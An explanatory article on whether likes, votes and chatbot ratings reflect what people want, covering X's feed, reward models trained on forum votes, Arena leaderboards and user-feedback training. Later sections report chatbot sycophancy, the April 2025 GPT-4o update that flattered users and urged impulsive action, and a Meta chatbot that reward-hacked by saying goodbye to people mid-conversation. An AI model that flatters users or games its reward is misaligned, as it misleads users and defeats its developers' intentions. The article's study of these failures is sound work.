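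The researchers found that posts from followed accounts were more likely to reach the For You feed if they expressed tradition, conformity to rules or the security of society, and less likely if they expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature.

For each person, the researchers then correlated two rankings of the 19 values, one by how important the person said each value was and the other by how much the algorithm favoured posts that expressed it. A correlation near 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated, and −1 would mean that one was the reverse of the other. For example, if someone ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, rules, and the algorithm favours them in the order rules, caring, nature, tradition, the correlation is −0.2.

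The average correlation was −0.150, compared with 0.302 between people's values and the values in posts from the accounts they followed. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's algorithm then selected posts from those accounts that leaned slightly against those values.

The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a preregistered replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The finding for Democrats therefore seems fairly reliable, while the algorithm may have been close to neutral for Republicans.

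Participants did not notice much of this. Their impressions of what the algorithm favoured correlated weakly but positively with their values, at 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans. They may have overlooked a real mismatch, which would be a reason not to rely on asking people whether their feed suits them. Or the 19 values may not cover everything they like about their feeds.

People also don't necessarily want to see posts that express their values. A nurse who values caring above all may want her feed to warn her about crime. Someone who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are planning. The accounts people follow suggest that they do generally like to see their own values expressed, but asking them about each tweet, as Milli and colleagues did, is a more direct way to measure what they want to see.

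### Likes, reposts and replies

X's algorithm uses predictions of what people will do, so one might expect users' own behaviour to go against their values too. Epstein and colleagues checked this by recording what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours. The table gives average correlations with people's own values:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
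| Posts people liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts people reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts people replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts mostly matched people's values. Replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. This makes sense because people rarely like posts by politicians they detest, but many reply to object.

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a press article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), blurs this distinction by stating that posts that clash with people's opinions draw more engagement than posts that match them. The correlations for likes and reposts are in the opposite direction, and likes and reposts account for far more of what people did.

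Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but they may have had a large effect on the feed. According to Epstein and colleagues, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like in Twitter's 2023 code. (The weights described by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics imply an even higher ratio.) Suppose X predicts a 5% chance that a user will like a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance that they will reply to it. For a post by a politician the user can't stand, the chances are 1% and 0.5%. If a reply counts as 27 likes, the photo scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.077 and the politician's post scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.145. The user sees the politician's post first, even though they are five times as likely to like the photo.

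If the user then replies, the software becomes more likely to predict replies to similar posts, and shows more of them. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats are more prone to this loop because they see more posts on X that conflict with their values.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch. Their data on individual behaviour include only 961 labelled actions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the results for replies are based on about 65 posts, divided between two parties. The researchers also didn't measure how people's values related to viewing time, which could shift the feed in the same direction. The posts with the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so some of the difference between the parties could come from what other users engaged with.

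Better support for the explanation comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He said predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that make people angry enough to respond), according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He added that this was no longer true. X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the correlations from 2024 no longer describe the feed, and a reply can be a useful signal when the software takes account of who is replying to whom.

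### Reasons to distrust the answers

Economists have often trusted what people choose over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. For example, someone who enjoys celebrity gossip may say they don't want more of it. Milli and colleagues' survey also asked participants how angry and hostile the tweets were, which might have reminded them that they ought to disapprove.

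However, participants didn't reject hostility towards both sides, as they should have if they were trying to look tolerant. The researchers built a third timeline for each participant from the ten of about twenty tweets that the participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less political hostility than the timeline ranked by engagement, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. The new timeline was also less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents.

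This weakens the suspicion that people were giving polite answers, but it raises the concern that a feed based on stated preferences may show people mostly what they already believe. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement gave people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preferences gave them fewer. The results may differ because people favour their own party deliberately but favour their own race or religion without meaning to.

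The timelines drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of them. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more to choose from. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. That may be an improvement, but the researchers had added a preference that the participants hadn't expressed.

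Epstein sees a similar danger in ranking posts by users' values. He told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality". He also guessed that many people do want to see a diverse set of posts, but said that he had no data on this. Whether to rank by values is a real choice, since Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, found almost no correlation (0.06) between the order of posts in such feeds and in feeds ranked by engagement. (The section on methods deals with attempts to build them.)

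Surveys have selection bias too. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, and people who answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Asking everyone once, when they open an account, would avoid some of this, but people are not very good at listing what they like. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news service had stated with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but the full lists overlapped much less. The researchers divided the number of categories in both lists by the number in either, and the average was only 0.23. Someone who names politics, health and science but mostly clicks on politics, sport and celebrities would score 0.2, because one of the five categories is in both lists. This person may be hiding an interest in celebrities, or may not have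 thought to mention it.

What people say they want can also depend on what platforms have already shown them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Someone whose opinions have shifted may well give different answers about which political posts they want. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm also influences which accounts people follow, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

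There is also a moral objection. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe their user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. That seems right for the party guest who wants somebody to take the chips away, but less obviously right for Dev. He may say he wants less football because he would like to be the sort of person who repairs things, and still enjoy the football very much after a day at work. A platform that hid it from him because of one answer could be paternalistic.

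It matters who decides to change a feed. If Dev asks for less football and can change his mind tomorrow, the platform is doing what he told it to. If the platform cuts his football because a survey of other people suggests that it is bad for them, he has much more reason to complain. Leaving his feed alone is also a choice, since somebody at the company has already decided how much an hour of viewing should count relative to a like.

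### How much of the gap is real

The objections show that a survey answer isn't the same as a considered preference. A participant who judges twenty tweets in a row has little time to reflect and often lacks information. This is reason to doubt the answers, but it doesn't make clicks more reliable. Even if Dev's answer is partly a pose, an hour of football may still be more than he wanted.

Later behaviour can help decide between the two. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, very moreish content lengthens each session but eventually drives people away, so retention gives the platform information that session length doesn't. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. If so, the answers reflect what people want, not just what they think sounds good. Retention is an imperfect test, because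 people also return out of habit.

The evidence best supports a mismatch between what people engage with and what they want when the content is political. Twitter's users slightly preferred the tweets that its ranking selected, except for political tweets. Politics is also where people have the most reason to pay attention to things they dislike.

The evidence is weaker against some kinds of clicks than others. Among X users, likes and reposts matched people's values moderately well, but replies, which nobody designed as a sign of approval, did not. Much of the criticism of engagement may therefore apply less to likes than to replies and viewing time. Loyalty and earlier votes can still influence likes, people can like articles they haven't read, and a like can match someone's values even when the post is wrong.

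Some likes, such as Dev's, are closer to survey answers than to ordinary behaviour. If the platform treats his like as one more reaction and gives it less weight than an hour of viewing, it discounts the only time he said what he wanted.

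## Language models trained on public votes

People who vote on Reddit or Stack Exchange (the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow) are mostly thinking of other readers. AI developers have used millions of their votes to train language models.

OpenAI first used Reddit scores to choose web pages for training GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and colleagues (2019) collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept those whose links had at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for points from votes. They took this as a sign that people had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. A page with 3 points counted as much as one with 3,000, and the scores were not part of the training text. If the voters behaved like the Reddit users whom Glenski and colleagues tracked, many had probably not opened the page.

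Two years later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic paired comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange and labelled the one with more upvotes "better". They added pairs made from Wikipedia edits, but about 70% of the data came from Stack Exchange. They first trained models to predict these labels, then trained them on a smaller set of comparisons that people had made for the purpose.

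Unlike Anthropic, researchers at Stanford published their Reddit pairs, which they built using a method from a 2022 paper. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from baking to legal advice. A larger successor, *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange.

### From two scores to a training example

Suppose someone asks a forum how to stop a tap dripping. Reply A has 16 upvotes and 2 downvotes, and reply B has 6 upvotes and 1 downvote. A developer can turn them into a training example as follows:

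1. Subtract the downvotes, which gives A a score of 14 and B a score of 5.
2. Label A "preferred" and B "rejected". (If the scores were equal, the developer would discard the pair.)
3. Save the question, the two replies and the label.
4. Train a reward model to give A a higher number than B.

The last step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers that the reward model gives the two replies, then

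P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose the reward model starts by giving A 0.4 and B 1.0. The difference is −0.6, which gives a 35% probability that people prefer A. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 1.04. Training changes the model to reduce the penalty, which raises A's number relative to B's. If A later gets 1.2 and B gets 0.7, the probability is 62% and the penalty is 0.47. Adding 10 to both numbers would not change the probability or the penalty, because both depend only on the difference.

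After training on many such pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has voted on. But it scores them from the text alone. If A's voters liked a joke in its last line, the model may learn to reward jokes.

The label also doesn't show how close the vote was, since scores of 6 and 5 would produce the same label as 14 and 5. *VPO* (2024) describes a way to keep some of this information by using the scores to set a target probability. If the target were A's share of the two scores, for example, it would be 14/19, or 74%, and training would stop widening the gap between r(A) and r(B) at about 1.03. With a plain label, a wider gap always reduces the penalty. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) used a margin that grew with the ratio between the two vote counts, instead of a target probability.

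It isn't clear how much the size of the gap between two answers' scores matters. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, trained separate models on pairs of Stack Exchange answers whose scores differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 points. On one test, the model trained on the smallest gaps did about five percentage points worse than the model trained on the largest, but on another it did about four points better. Many Stack Exchange answers have few votes, and a score of 2 against 1 may reflect the judgement of someone who knew the subject rather than luck.

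The Qwen team also counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. If acceptance attracts votes from other people, as research by Gantayat and colleagues suggests, it affects the score twice.

### What posting times can and can't correct

Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the Stanford researchers kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted first. Suppose one comment appears at 9:00 and gets 40 points, and another appears at 11:00 and gets 25. The first may have scored higher only because of its two-hour head start, so the pair is excluded. If the later comment instead gets 60 points, it has scored higher despite having less time, and the pair is kept.

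This corrects for the head start but not for herding, which may have helped the 11:00 comment win. The researchers acknowledge that people who voted without seeing the scores might have preferred the other comment.

Posting times also can't separate helpfulness from a community's other tastes. *ComPO* (2024) trained one reward model with the subreddit's name and one without it, and the first predicted preferences more accurately. The Stanford researchers warn that a model trained on r/askculinary will do poorly on r/askcarguys. A developer who combines all 18 subreddits to train a general chatbot gets a mixture of norms that may not match those of any single community.

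The researchers chose communities that value helpful answers, which should limit how many votes jokes get, but a funny answer can still outscore a more useful one. Group loyalty can also affect the labels. About 11% of the pairs come from r/changemyview, where people debate contested opinions and may upvote the side they agree with. Less than 1% come from r/askhistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources. The researchers caution that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

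The dataset also reflects who votes. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. Among accounts that had made their votes public, the most active 10% cast 86% of the votes, according to *Cura* (2023).

### Forum votes in recent models

Forum votes were still useful in 2025, at least those from Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. They then tested how often it agreed with people who had compared chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena, and how well it did on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

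| Source of the votes | Agreement with Arena users | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% |

Reddit votes were little help in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, since guessing would agree with Arena users half the time. Votes on mathematics answers worked almost as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange. This seems to conflict with the Stanford researchers' warning about unrelated subreddits. The findings may differ because Stack Exchange's sites have similar rules about what makes a good answer, whereas subreddits set their own.

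The team then trained on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data made the models better at spotting answers with deliberate errors, but not at predicting more subjective preferences. Early in training, the reward model correctly judged 82% of pairs when people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. More data gradually improved its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, without reducing its accuracy on the others.

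Qwen then took the reward model trained on votes, trained it further on in-house comparisons, and used it to train a language model. Including the votes raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an in-house coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. The tests followed the method of a benchmark that uses AI judges, so AI judges probably graded these too, and the gains may partly reflect their preferences.

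Votes may matter less where software can check the answer. Wang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use automatic checks for mathematics and code, so reward models matter most for subjective qualities. Developers also say little about their data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, and it is also unclear how much forum votes contributed to the leading models of 2026. In the clearer examples from that year, people vote on the output of AI models.

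### Blind votes between two models

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, is the best-known site for public votes on language models' answers. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor chooses the better answer or declares a tie. Arena says it has collected more than 82 million votes.

The site ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry formula, except that r is the strength of a whole model instead of the quality of one answer. The formula can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula predicts that A will usually beat C. The site multiplies the strengths by a constant to get larger numbers, as in chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, excluding ties.

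Blind voting removes several of the motives that affect likes, such as Ben's wish to greet his cousin and Emil's habit of following the count. Visitors also ask the question themselves and see both answers, so they are less likely to vote on a headline alone. They may still recognise a model by its writing style, and they may be unable to tell which answer is true if they don't know the subject. People can also try to manipulate the ranking with dishonest votes, so some arenas verify their users or limit each person to one account.

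### How length, formatting and tone affect votes

Length has a large effect on blind votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (September 2025) describes a rival arena in which users occasionally compare two answers during an ordinary chat. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The percentages don't add up to 100 partly because users could call both answers good or both bad.

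These figures don't separate length from quality, because a better model may simply write more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate them by adding style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + g × z).

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, relative to their combined length, and g measures how strongly length affects votes. The researchers used the votes to estimate both g and every model's strength. They added similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

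The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the standardised scale should win 56% of the time, while an answer with one more unit of lists should win only 51%. Adjusting for style dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

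Tone also affects how people vote. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to classify the tone of answers on the same site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The number of emojis made almost no difference once the researchers had allowed for tone and formatting. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Some people ask chatbots to insult them, and Arena suggests that these users rewarded the models that did so.

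Scale AI found that users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder.

All of these results are observational. A long answer may win because it explains a step that the short one left out, in which case adjusting for length would penalise a real advantage. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that style itself matters. Adjusting for style made little difference to how well their models predicted the judgements of trained annotators who followed guidelines, but it made a substantial difference to how well they predicted Arena votes. The annotators may be better at ignoring a pleasant layout, or they may have valued other things because of their guidelines.

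### The Leaderboard Illusion

A company that wants a high rank can also test many versions of a model and publish only the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the version with the highest score favours versions that scored well by luck. Suppose a company tests 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 1220. To see whether this could happen on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

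Arena replied that these two scores were consistent with each other because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit from the difference.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new users voted on the released model. An 11-point lead would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to less than 52%.

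New votes correct for luck but not for real differences in how well the versions attract votes. Arena doesn't think they should, since it sees helping companies find their best model as a benefit. Whether that model is best for anything else depends on why people voted for it. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference. That entry was among the models that dropped when Arena adjusted the ranking for style and tone.

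Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to Arena's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, which companies could use to train models for the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors write. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so it doesn't show that the model's win rate would have risen as much with real voters.

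Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers release only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions if there was capacity. It also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The blogger Simon Willison thought Arena's first response had missed the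 main point, which was that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the scores they chose.

### Arena votes as training data

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these comparisons, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to correct for both biases. In July it introduced a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account.

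The same month, Arena launched rankings by reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). These can rank a new model before people vote on it, but if voters liked long, cheerful answers, the reward models may have learned to score such answers higher. Even a small share of such votes could matter in training. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the data towards a format was enough to introduce a significant bias.

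Developers can also train directly on the votes. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on five million of its votes, combined with scores for how well images met explicit criteria. One of the generators, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard. This shows the training made its images more popular with Arena's voters, whose earlier choices had supplied the training data. People who don't use the site might rank them differently.

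## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Unlike visitors to Arena, who come to compare models, most people use a chatbot for tasks such as writing an email or fixing a tap, and they rate an answer only if they feel like it. Companies collect these ratings because they cost little and come from the product's intended users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta trained a chatbot on these ratings. They argue that paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

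### What changes when nobody else sees the rating

Chatbot ratings are private, which should weaken several of the motives behind public likes. Users can't show friends which party they support by rating an answer, and they can't see how many others liked it. If a chatbot had written Maria's instructions for fixing a tap, Emil would have had no earlier likes to add to, and Ben would have had no cousin to please.

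Other motives should remain. Chloe might still press thumbs up if the chatbot agreed with her about landlords. Ana would still rate the repair before she knew whether it would last. Dev might press the button to get more answers of the same kind. Mood matters too, since someone who has just finished their tax return may rate the last answer higher than an equally good one from an hour earlier. All this is inference from how the button works. Researchers could test part of it by showing some users how other people had rated the same answer.

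Reactions to chatbot messages may be even more selective than reactions on public sites. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

People also tend to give a heart when they end a conversation on a friendly note. They may still be using it as a greeting, even though no person receives it. McDonald compares a like to a nod, and a heart under "Have a wonderful evening!" seems very similar to one. Such a heart is weak evidence of whether the chatbot's earlier answers were good.

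### How people rate advice that agrees with them

Enjoying being agreed with is probably the most troublesome of the remaining motives, because ratings given for that reason reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how people rate sycophantic responses, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

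In one experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written a post on r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four posts for which the top comment said the poster was in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the opposite verdict. Some participants read an answer that took the poster's side, and others read one in a similar style that made the top comment's arguments.

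In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were among people whom the chatbot had supported:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
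| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

The difference in rated quality is modest. For people's own conflicts, it was about 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Judging by the confidence interval, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so if you picked one person at random from each group, the one the chatbot had supported would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. You could easily miss such a difference in a few dozen ratings, but a reward model trained on a million would probably learn it.

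People may not notice that they are rewarding agreement. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as the other group did. If you are convinced that you were right, an adviser who agrees seems to have good judgement. You may then rate the advice highly out of sincerity rather than vanity, but your rating is only as reliable as the belief you asked the adviser to check.

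The experiments don't show how a balanced answer would have done. The chatbot in the comparison group condemned what people had done, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of harsh criticism. It also wasn't established that the people who discussed their own conflicts were in the wrong. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have deserved support. For the imagined conflicts, the outside verdict came from a top-voted Reddit comment, which has the same weaknesses as any other Reddit score.

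Cheng and colleagues also gave eleven language models 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may do better or worse. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants, and find that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

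### Rated conversations with Claude

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might leave people "disempowered", meaning that their beliefs were inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions did not reflect their own values.

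A language model rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. A chatbot might distort a user's beliefs by agreeing that the government is spying on them. It might replace their value judgements by declaring their partner "toxic" and telling them to leave. It might take over their actions by writing every message they send to someone they are dating and telling them how many hours to wait before replying.

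Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. But it was well below average where a distorted value judgement or action had apparently occurred, as when a user regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

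This contrast makes sense, because people can only mark an answer down for misleading them if they know that it did. Someone who sends a message and immediately regrets it knows that something went wrong, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy may think that Claude has helped them see the truth.

The lower ratings are partly a result of the method, however. The researchers identified distorted actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to be unhappy with the chatbot. They could also see only what users wrote in the same conversation. If a user gave a script a thumbs up and regretted using it a few days later, the data would include the thumbs up but not the regret.

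Sharma and colleagues acknowledge two larger limits. They treated each rating as applying to a whole conversation, so a rating may reflect a good recipe rather than the bad relationship advice that followed. They also don't know how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who come for reassurance may rate generously whatever the chatbot tells them. The pattern was similar across subjects, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships more kindly than those about software can't fully explain it. But people who discuss the same subject can still differ in how generously they rate.

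The classifier adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. An error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and so into the group with high ratings.

Selection also affects trends in the ratings. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Users may have begun to rely on Claude more. But if Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have pressed thumbs down to complain about them, and conversations about personal problems would have made up a larger share of the ratings even if they had not become more common overall.

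The researchers then tested whether a reward model would pass these preferences on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used a reward model to select the best answer. If half of the answers to a prompt were disempowering, a reward model that always scored those answers below the others would select one from a set of four only when all four were disempowering, about 6% of the time. A reward model that always scored them above the others would select one almost every time.

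Anthropic had trained the reward model they tested to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Having it choose from more answers left the share of disempowering ones roughly unchanged. It therefore didn't show the strong preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't protect against them either. The test used artificial prompts that don't represent normal use, and the software that judged the answers sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

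### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company said that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

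OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. The company said this signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data were.

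OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, including the use of thumbs ratings, had each looked beneficial but may have contributed to the problem in combination. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine to make training reward flattery. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 4 points higher. With 70% of the weight on the primary signal and 30% on thumbs, the candid answer still leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 points. If another signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher and takes 10% of the weight from the primary signal, the candid answer's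 lead becomes 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1, so training rewards flattery. Had that signal been added without thumbs, the candid answer would have led by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 points. OpenAI has not published the real weights or measured how much each change contributed.

The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users.

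The user trial was a poor check on this fault. If people give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will tend to do well when the company counts the same kind of ratings. A test can reveal the problem only if it measures something else, as the experts' impressions did.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, based on early usage and other signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback helped reveal the problem, though it had probably also helped cause it. The company said it would in future block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials looked good.

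### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with hearts shows more clearly what such training does, because the researchers could change only the weight on user feedback. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages to predict whether a user would add a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the data.

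The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because of what users did later. People whose share of messages marked with a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This suggests that hearts carry some information about satisfaction, but people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

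The reward model predicted hearts well. The researchers used it to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. A company could use it to spot an unpopular version before release. However, the researchers had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a model learns to maximise it.

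To see what happens then, they trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on the judgements of trained annotators. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
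| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and with the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes did so repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. This is called reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers saw no such hacking with the smaller weight, although "bye" still became nearly three times as common. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

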